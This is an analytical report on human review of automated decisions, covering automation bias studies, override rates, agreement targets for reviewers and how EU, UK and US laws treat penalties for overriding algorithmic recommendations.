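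A later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), found that advisers were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it, which makes automation bias an unlikely main explanation. *How context matters* (2025), another study of the Polish system, argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the reviewer's circumstances. It identifies influences from policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology. An employer or a ministry can change most of these.

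The figure of 0.58% also understates how much advisers influenced the results. They decided how to phrase the questions, and the ministry advised them to hide the predefined answers from the unemployed person. The list of reasons for difficulty in finding work did not include homelessness, so some advisers ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" for a homeless person. Others made sure the person was put in the lowest profile whatever the score. An inspector who counted overrides would miss this, although advisers can change the outcome as surely by picking the answers as by changing the profile. Advisers did not always use this discretion to help the unemployed person.

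### Domestic violence risk scores in Spain

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman's partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer goes through a form with her, marking whether items such as the use of weapons are present, and the software calculates a risk level. Officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time at the lowest levels, and may guard her house or track the man's movements at the highest.

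Spanish police officers can manually raise the risk level VioGén assigns if they think the danger is greater. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a 2014 study which found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, gives the same figure. According to a passage from the audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raised the level even less often when they felt overworked.

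elDiario.es reported that Spain's interior ministry dismissed the audit because it relied on 31 interviews, while police had made more than five million risk assessments. This is a fair criticism of the finding about overwork, but it does not refute the 95% figure, which officials themselves gave to The New York Times for *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). However, all of these sources may be repeating the 2014 study, in which case the figure comes from a single old measurement.

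Some scores that officers left unchanged had terrible consequences. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 homicides and found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women killed at negligible or low risk. In 2018 a judge refused a mother's request to stop her husband from visiting their children, partly because the police had recorded a low risk. Seven months after she went to the police, her husband killed both children. The judge had the authority to grant her request, but had received the score as part of the evidence.

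These cases do not show how often officers should have raised the level. A low score does not rule out risk, and about 14% of the women at that level later reported further harm. Homicide is much rarer. The psychologist in charge of VioGén estimated the chance of a woman being killed after reporting at about one in 10,000. If officers raised every low score, they would have fewer resources to protect the women in greatest danger.

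A researcher could try to assess the officers by comparing women whose level they raised with women whose level they left alone, but the comparison could mislead. The extra protection might prevent the attack that the officer predicted, which would make a good override look unnecessary. Spain announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

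### An experiment with recruiters and lenders

Neither field case shows what reviewers would do if they could override freely. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this in an online experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, and asked each to choose between the applicants in 12 pairs.

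The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. Recruiters earned more if a person they chose had done more sums, and lenders earned more if a person they chose had repaid more.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment's three groups. One group of 460 participants decided without AI. Another 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The remaining 474 used a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told AI users which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

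Despite the warning, participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Participants without AI tended to favour women. Those with the fair AI showed no such tendency, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

However, participants often did not follow the AI's recommendations. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. They found that German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to favour the kind of applicant they already preferred, so a high override rate went together with poor oversight.

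In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers from the experiment said they saw their role as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

The experiment probably underestimates what a careful reviewer can contribute, because participants saw only six characteristics of each applicant and could not look for information the software lacked. It is better evidence on whether reviewers resist biased advice. Participants did not resist it, even though they knew about the bias and no manager was discouraging them.

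### Wrong recommendations in medicine

Medical studies can measure errors more directly, because the researchers usually know the correct diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

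Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Even the very experienced radiologists rated most of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong, although they were free to reject it.

The drop compares accuracy after wrong advice with accuracy after correct advice, so some of it may reflect the help that correct suggestions gave rather than harm from wrong ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, separates the two effects by recording each participant's diagnosis before and after the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among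 students. The harm may have been smaller than in the mammogram study partly because participants had already committed to an answer.

Two studies from 2026 also found that people often follow wrong automated advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software suggested the right answer and 40.0% when it did not. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* was a small study, mostly of nurses. Participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though on average they reported trusting these less than the correct ones.

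The same paper contrasts its result with a more encouraging 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, though they relied little on the AI overall. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes what is apparently the same study, and reports that wrong advice still made participants significantly less accurate than they were without help. Specialists can evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent. The pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues did much better than the radiologists. A reviewer's reliability seems to depend heavily on the task and on how the software presents its advice, so a good result in one clinic is weak evidence about an insurer's claims department.

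### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that oversight rules can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, and the others either emphasise human discretion or call for "meaningful" oversight.

Green first argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often override algorithms that assess defendants before trial, but typically to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. They have also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green adds that explaining an algorithm's output, a popular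 remedy, can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

Green also argues that requiring human review creates a false sense of security if reviewers cannot catch the errors, which leads legislators and courts to accept systems they would otherwise have rejected. In 2016, for instance, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The requirement also shifts blame for mistakes from the officials who chose the system to front-line staff who have little power over it.

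Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, including evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that is acceptable only when staff override it often.

Defenders of human review can accept much of this but deny that people are bound to fail. The EDPS also warns against using reviewers to excuse a defective system, but holds that oversight can work if organisations meet the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out. It cites research in which people who saw a system fail during training later showed less automation bias. It also cites a 2023 study suggesting that simple explanations can reduce overreliance when a task is difficult and people have an incentive to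 get it right.

Green cites contrary evidence that automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. Both findings could be true, since being told to be careful has much less effect than having been misled. Green also mentions a real-world exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that child welfare staff were able to override many of the errors made by a tool for screening reports about families.

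The Polish case gives the defenders some support. Advisers doubted the software but faced warnings, paperwork and sometimes a ban on changes, so their failure to override it does not prove they were incapable of doing so. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, is similar. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and understanding to override the results, but many processed notices without proper review because management wanted them to get through a high volume.

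Removing such pressure would probably lead to more overrides, but they might not be better ones. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment faced no such pressure, overrode often and still let discrimination through. Defenders therefore need to show that a particular arrangement catches errors, which is close to what Green asks for. The remaining disagreement is about timing, since Green would keep the system out of use until the agency had this evidence, while Article 22 of the GDPR and California's law on coverage denials let an organisation start without testing its reviewers.

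### Why an override rate proves little

An organisation may cite its override rate as evidence that its reviewers are doing their job. Suppose two teams of reviewers each review 10,000 recommendations and override 100, and every override is correct.

| | Desk A | Desk B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 500 | 125 |
| Errors corrected | 100 | 100 |
| Errors let through | 400 | 25 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
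| Share of errors caught | 20% | 80% |

Desk A lets through 16 times as many errors as Desk B, although their override rates are identical. This is partly because Desk A has worse software and partly because its reviewers are worse at catching errors. If they caught 80% of the errors, as Desk B's reviewers do, only 100 would get through.

In general, the override rate is

*e·c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers change, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that they change. At both desks *f* is zero. Desk A's rate is 5% × 20% and Desk B's is 1.25% × 80%, and both come to 1%. An inspector who knows only the override rate has one number from which to work out three unknowns. A manager who wanted a more impressive rate could also raise *f*, by having reviewers change recommendations that were right.

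The override rate does limit how many errors reviewers can have corrected, because each correction requires an override. If the Polish software put 5% of people in the wrong profile, advisers who changed 0.58% of profiles corrected at most about 12% of the errors by doing so. If it was wrong about only 0.5% of people, they could have corrected every error. A very low override rate is therefore strong evidence against the review process if an inspector can show that the system makes many mistakes, but very weak evidence otherwise.

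### Test cases and first judgments

To tell whether reviewers use their power to override, an inspector needs cases in which the right answer is known, such as the planted errors that the Dutch data protection authority recommends. Airport security already uses a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) presents it as a model for keeping reviewers of automated decisions alert.

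If someone planted 50 wrong recommendations in each desk's work, Desk A's reviewers would catch about ten and Desk B's about 40, assuming the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones. Chance would be very unlikely to produce so large a gap. A manager who chose the errors would be tempted to plant obvious ones, such as an impossible birth year, but an outside auditor could use real mistakes found on appeal, with the names changed. The organisation would also have to make sure that no planted refusal reached a real person.

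For some decisions, nobody knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of fairness in hiring, where it is unclear whether an employer's reviewers must adopt the software provider's idea of fairness. A reviewer who departs from that idea may be correcting an error or making one. Test cases work best for factual mistakes, such as a recommendation, contradicted by the therapist's notes, to discharge the stroke patient. They are less useful when two good physicians would disagree about a borderline patient.

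The Dutch authority also suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the software's output, and the EDPS suggests the same for tasks that are not urgent. This shows the software's influence even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the software recommends refusing 100 requests. A physician would approve 30 of them before seeing the recommendations, but approves only five after seeing them. The software has changed 25 decisions, whether rightly or wrongly.

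Where the right answers are known, reviewers' first judgments can also show why they miss errors. If Desk A's reviewers had initially given the right answer in 300 of the 400 errors they let through, they then deferred to the software in those cases, either because they trusted it too much or because they feared the consequences of disagreeing. A target like the one alleged for nH Predict could produce this pattern. If they had been wrong from the start in nearly all 400, they probably lacked the information, skill or time to judge the cases correctly, and encouraging them to disagree more would help little.

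Recording a first judgment in every case would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save, so most organisations would do it only for a sample. Reviewers might then take more care with the sampled files than with the rest, and the results would overstate how well they usually review cases. Time logs could reveal this, for instance if reviewers spent eight minutes on each sampled file and one minute on each of the others.

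## What the laws say about targets that penalise disagreement

Reviewers may have a financial reason to let through errors they spot. None of the laws covered so far mentions targets for agreeing with software, so lawyers have to infer from more general rules whether employers may set them.

### A desk with a 97% target

In a hypothetical review team, each reviewer handles 300 cases in a 7.5-hour day, or one every 90 seconds. Reviewers lose their bonus for the day if they agree with the software in fewer than 97% of cases. The software is wrong in 5% of cases.

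A perfect reviewer would override all 15 wrong recommendations, reach only 95% agreement and lose the bonus. To keep the bonus, a reviewer can override at most nine recommendations a day, so at least six wrong ones must stand, and more if the reviewer overrides any correct ones. Over 220 working days, that is at least 1,320 wrong decisions per reviewer.

In general, if the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases and the target is *T*, the share of cases in which an error must stand is at least

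*e* − (1 − *T*)

whenever *e* is greater than 1 − *T*. The same target does less harm with better software. At an error rate of 2%, a perfect reviewer would override six cases on an average day and keep the bonus. But some days bring more errors than others. If they occur at random, the perfect reviewer would still lose the bonus on about one day in twelve.

The pace of work also encourages reviewers to agree with automated decisions. If an override takes six minutes to write up, 15 overrides take an hour and a half, which leaves about 76 seconds for each of the other 285 cases.

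An inspector may be able to spot the conflict without opening a case file. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the AI Act requires a provider's technical documentation to state the system's overall expected accuracy. If the provider expects 95% accuracy and the employer requires reviewers to agree with the system 97% of the time, the employer appears to be paying them to approve errors. The employer could reply that the system is more accurate on the employer's cases than the provider expected, but it would need figures to show this.

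### Data protection law

A target that penalises a bank's loan reviewers for disagreeing with an automated system is evidence that the loan decisions were solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. If they were, the bank needs one of the article's three exceptions. The target is not in itself a breach, because Article 22 does not mention targets.

Official guidance makes this evidence fairly strong, though not conclusive. The Spanish data protection authority cites a limit on how many decisions reviewers may dispute as an example of lost independence, and this desk has a limit of nine a day. *Meaningful Human Intervention*, the Dutch authority's consultation draft, describes a firm that assesses insurance claims and tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The example shows how an organisation's interests can get in the way of meaningful involvement. The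 draft also warns that targets may leave reviewers too little time.

A lawyer could also draw on the SCHUFA ruling, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision because lenders drew strongly on it. A bank can usually attribute a high agreement rate to good software, but not when a rule requires agreement however good the software is. The bank's best defence is that its reviewers override up to nine recommendations a day and so have actual influence on the results. A court could accept this for the desk as a whole and still find that no human really decided the cases in which a reviewer disagreed but kept quiet. Those applicants would be hard to identify, because the reviewers' doubts were not recorded.

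Courts have said little about reviewers' incentives. *Meaningful Human Intervention* cites an Austrian ruling that controllers must train and instruct reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. A bonus for agreement would work against that training, but the ruling, as cited, does not address pay.

The clearest official statement comes from the UK regulator, the ICO. *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* repeats the ICO's 2019 advice against penalising overrides and adds that staff should have suitable incentives to override a system where necessary. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The desk clearly fails this guidance. However, the ICO wrote it for the old Article 22, and the five criteria in its March 2026 draft do not mention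 penalties.

The ICO, the British regulator, also expects employers to produce evidence that managers do not rely too heavily on scores. In its review of recruitment software, it criticised employers who could not consistently show how they prevented this when there were many applications. An employer with a written target for how often managers agree with the scores would find this even harder to show.

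### The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

As with the head of recruitment's monthly list, whether the bonus breaches the deployer's duty in Article 26(2) of the AI Act depends on how a court reads "authority". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists authority among five principles for designing oversight, and takes it to mean that "overriding carries no career cost under a throughput metric". If a court read Article 26 this way, the bonus rule would itself be a breach.

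Laux and Ruschemeier make a similar legal argument. They read Article 26 together with Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective, and argue that deployers should have to make reviewers aware of automation bias insofar as they control its causes, such as workload. This argument applies better to the 90-second pace than to the bonus. A reviewer who recognises an error but approves it to earn the bonus is not over-relying on the software, so the word "authority" is a better basis for challenging the target.

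The Act's text gives the employer no clear basis for limiting overrides, even on the argument that the Act aims to reduce risk and too many overrides increase it. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, describes a European Parliament amendment that would have supported this argument by requiring overseers not to interfere where this would increase risks or harm the system's performance. The final Act does not contain that language.

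These duties begin in December 2027 for most decisions about people. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to a desk like this one if its decisions significantly affect people, so *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) goes too far for this case when it argues that, until the duties begin, only contracts, if anything, will settle whether human oversight is real. A customer could still usefully ban agreement targets in its contract with the company that runs the desk.

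People harmed by the desk's decisions cannot rely on a specific EU law on AI liability either. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025 and has not replaced it. They may have lost little, because the draft, as Laux points out, seemed not to apply where a human overseer stood between the system's output and the damage.

The Platform Work Directive comes closest to banning the target, because its protection of overseers probably covers a lost bonus. But if a reviewer stops at nine overrides and keeps the bonus, the platform has not treated that reviewer adversely, even though it has wrongly suspended six drivers. The reviewer, or a union, would have to persuade a court that the threat of losing the bonus is itself adverse treatment.

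### American health insurers

At a US health insurer, a physician may see only the requests that software recommends refusing. All 300 recommendations are then refusals, so a 97% agreement target requires the physician to refuse 97% of the requests. At least six patients a day are wrongly refused care as a result.

Neither the federal rules for Medicare Advantage nor the 2024 memo on algorithms mentions staff targets, so a target could only be evidence that the insurer ignored a patient's circumstances. The closest a court has come to ruling on such a target is in the nH Predict lawsuit, where it ordered pay and disciplinary records to be handed over but left open whether the alleged 1% target was lawful.

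California's 2024 law on coverage denials also does not mention targets that penalise disagreement. If a physician reads the file, concludes that the patient needs the care and still signs the refusal, the physician has not determined that the care is unnecessary. The patient's lawyer could argue that the software made that decision, but would need the physician's testimony or a note written at the time to prove it.

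Separate federal rules on claims and appeals, issued under the Affordable Care Act, deal with pay much more directly. They bar most private health plans from basing hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely a claims reviewer is to support denials. The rules don't mention software and don't cover Medicare Advantage. Where reviewers see only recommended denials, a target for agreeing with the recommendations probably breaks these rules. The insurer would say that it rewards agreement rather than denial, but this is a weak defence because every agreement is then a denial.

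For decisions such as those on jobs and loans, California's privacy regulations count a human as involved only if the reviewer bases the decision on an analysis of the file. A reviewer who agrees with the system to earn a bonus has arguably not done so. The target would not be unlawful, but the business would lose its exemption from the duties on automated decisions.

### The laws compared

| Law | What the reviewer must be able to do | Are targets addressed? | Who can inspect the records | Who must prove what | Sanction | Can the affected person sue? | Applies from |
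|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Change the decision after considering all relevant data (guidance) | Not in the text; strong evidence of solely automated decisions | Data protection authorities | Controller must show real involvement (Amsterdam appeal ruling) | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | Yes | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Alter the decision before it takes effect (draft guidance) | Not in the text; older ICO guidance opposes penalties for overriding | Information Commission | Organisation should keep a record of human involvement | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | Yes | February 2026 |
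| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Disregard, override or reverse the output | Not in the text; arguably a breach by the deployer | Market surveillance authorities; AI Office for some systems | Authority must show a lack of authority or support (inferred) | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Not under the Act; can complain and ask for an explanation | December 2027; August 2028 for AI in products |
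| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Override automated decisions | Not by name; withholding the bonus is probably a breach | Data protection authorities; courts can order disclosure | Overseer may have to prove the employer's motive | Set nationally; up to the GDPR ceiling for data protection breaches | Platform workers can; overseers depend on national law | December 2026, through national laws that most countries still lack |
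| Medicare Advantage rules | Review medical refusals before they go out | No; evidence only | CMS | Insurer in a fast appeal; patient in a lawsuit | Warnings, fines, limits on enrolment | Normally only after the appeals process | January 2024 |
| California coverage law | Decide medical necessity by reviewing and considering the file | No; evidence only | Department of Managed Health Care or Department of Insurance | Regulator must show a failure to comply | Penalty for each failure; no amount set | No express right; can seek external review | January 2025 |
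| California privacy regulations | Analyse the output and change the decision | No; may remove the exemption for human involvement | Privacy agency, attorney general | Not specified | Fines for each violation | No | January 2027 |

### Logging, audit and protection

Several proposals would make it easier to prove whether reviewers have real authority. The simplest is to log each disagreement and the reason for it. The ICO's older guidance says that analysing why and how often reviewers accept or reject outputs is a key part of monitoring. But requiring a reason only for overrides discourages reviewers from overriding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement too, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

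Requiring a reason for every agreement would take 95 minutes a day (285 reasons at 20 seconds each), and most of the reasons would soon become stock phrases. A better rule would be to ask for reasons for 15 agreements a day, chosen at random after the reviewer has decided.

An inspector could also detect the target's influence from a log without knowing which recommendations were wrong. If errors occurred at random in 5% of cases, a perfect reviewer would make at least ten overrides on more than 90% of days. If reviewers often stopped at exactly nine and almost never reached ten, carelessness or fatigue could hardly explain it. The inspector would need daily totals, because a monthly average would hide the pattern.

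Managers could use the same log to find out who disagrees most, and fear of this deterred advisers in Poland. *Meaningful Human Intervention* suggests that organisations can help prevent this deterrent effect through how they monitor reviewers and how they explain the monitoring to them. One solution would be to give auditors the full log and line managers only totals for the whole desk.

Outside auditors could catch problems the organisation prefers to overlook, if they look beyond checklists. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with tests of whether oversight works in practice. Its sample checklist covers whether reviewers know about their tendency to overtrust AI, have had adequate training, and have a stop button. The invented desk could tick all three boxes, but test cases with known errors would reveal a problem,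 and the bonus rules would help explain it.

The EDPS wants outside audits to cover how much reviewers rely on the system, whether they have enough time, and whether the organisation's culture encourages them to challenge it. Auditors should also ask for the rules on reviewers' pay, which are easier to check than culture. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases as well as counting overrides.

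Legislators could also extend the Platform Work Directive's protection to reviewers in other sectors. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, which would protect a reviewer who reported the target but not one who only overrode a tenth recommendation. A general ban on penalising good-faith overrides would protect this reviewer too. It would be easier to enforce against a written bonus formula than against a dismissal, because the reason for the penalty is written into the formula. Employers might then switch to informal pressure, such as giving unpopular shifts to those who disagree. Reviewers would need a rule that makes the employer prove it had another reason, like the rule that already protects platform workers under the directive.

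### Institutionalised distrust

Laux's more ambitious proposal draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because its institutions are built on distrust: elections, courts and the separation of powers all guard against officials who may fail or abuse their position. Laux would design oversight of AI in the same way, with institutions that plan for human overseers who may lack competence or have the wrong incentives.

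Laux sets out six principles:

- **Justification.** An organisation must give reasons for using a system and evidence that the proposed oversight works.
- **Periodical mandates.** Auditors rotate, so that they do not become too close to the companies that hire them.
- **Collective decisions.** Several people decide together.
- **Limited competence of institutions.** No single oversight body gains too much power.
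- **Justiciability and accountability.** People can appeal or go to court.
- **Transparency.** Organisations disclose how oversight works and how well overseers perform.

Requiring justification would do the most to address the agreement target. Laux builds on Green's demand that an agency produce evidence before using an algorithm, and would also test how reviewers' incentives affect their work. An employer would have to show that reviewers catch errors while the bonus is in force. Reviewers at this desk could catch at most nine in 15 errors without losing the bonus, so the employer could not show that its oversight was reliable.

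Collective decisions would help much less. Laux compares them to a jury of twelve, which protects against the chance that some members are corrupt, but two reviewers with the same bonus have the same reason to agree with the software. Laux also raises the option of making individual overseers liable in cases of intent or negligence, but this could backfire. A reviewer who knowingly approved a wrong refusal would be easy to hold liable, while the manager who set the target might escape liability.

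The principles also conflict with one another. Laux acknowledges that rotation may remove auditors just as they become competent. Laux also wants technical standards under the AI Act to require companies to disclose performance data, but if companies published only their agreement rates, each would have a reason to raise its own. They should publish the share of known errors that reviewers caught.

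An employer could cite doubts about reviewers' competence and motives to justify monitoring them more closely, perhaps with an agreement target. Laux anticipates that the principles might be used to compare people's performance with AI, but rejects this as their purpose. At the invented desk, the employer created the bad incentive, so distrust should extend to whoever sets reviewers' targets. Laux developed the principles mainly for public bodies, working from the draft AI Act. Laux expects them to reduce the effect of wrong incentives but has not tested this.

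### The employer's case and a lawful measure

Employers have good reasons to measure reviewers. People in the same situation should get the same decision whoever reads the file. Reviewers also have biases, as the Joint Research Centre experiment showed. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that excessive correction is costly for the deployer and may violate the rights of the people affected. A manager who ignored a reviewer's unusual pattern of overrides could be failing those people.

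Agreement with the software is a poor measure of consistency. If two reviewers read the same 300 files and each overrides nine, with no overlap, both meet the 97% target but disagree with each other in 18 cases. If the software was wrong in 15 of the files, two reviewers who made no mistakes would override the same 15 and agree with each other in every case, but both would miss the target and lose the bonus.

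An employer that wants consistency could give several reviewers the same 50 files without the software's output and discuss the cases where their decisions differ. To measure quality, it could use test cases with known answers and count separately how many wrong recommendations each reviewer catches and how many right ones they change. A single accuracy score would not be enough, because a reviewer at this desk who approves every recommendation is right 95% of the time.

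The employer could still use the agreement rate to decide whose files to check. A reviewer who agreed in 99.8% of a month's cases would deserve as much attention as one who agreed in 88%. Someone other than the line manager would reread a sample, and a low rate alone would never reduce anyone's pay. The employer would also set the daily number of cases by timing careful reviews, allowing for the time that overrides take.

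A measure like this should be compatible with the European and Californian rules because it leaves reviewers free to disagree. Linking pay to the test results would still be risky for a platform, because the Platform Work Directive seems to protect even mistaken overrides made in good faith.
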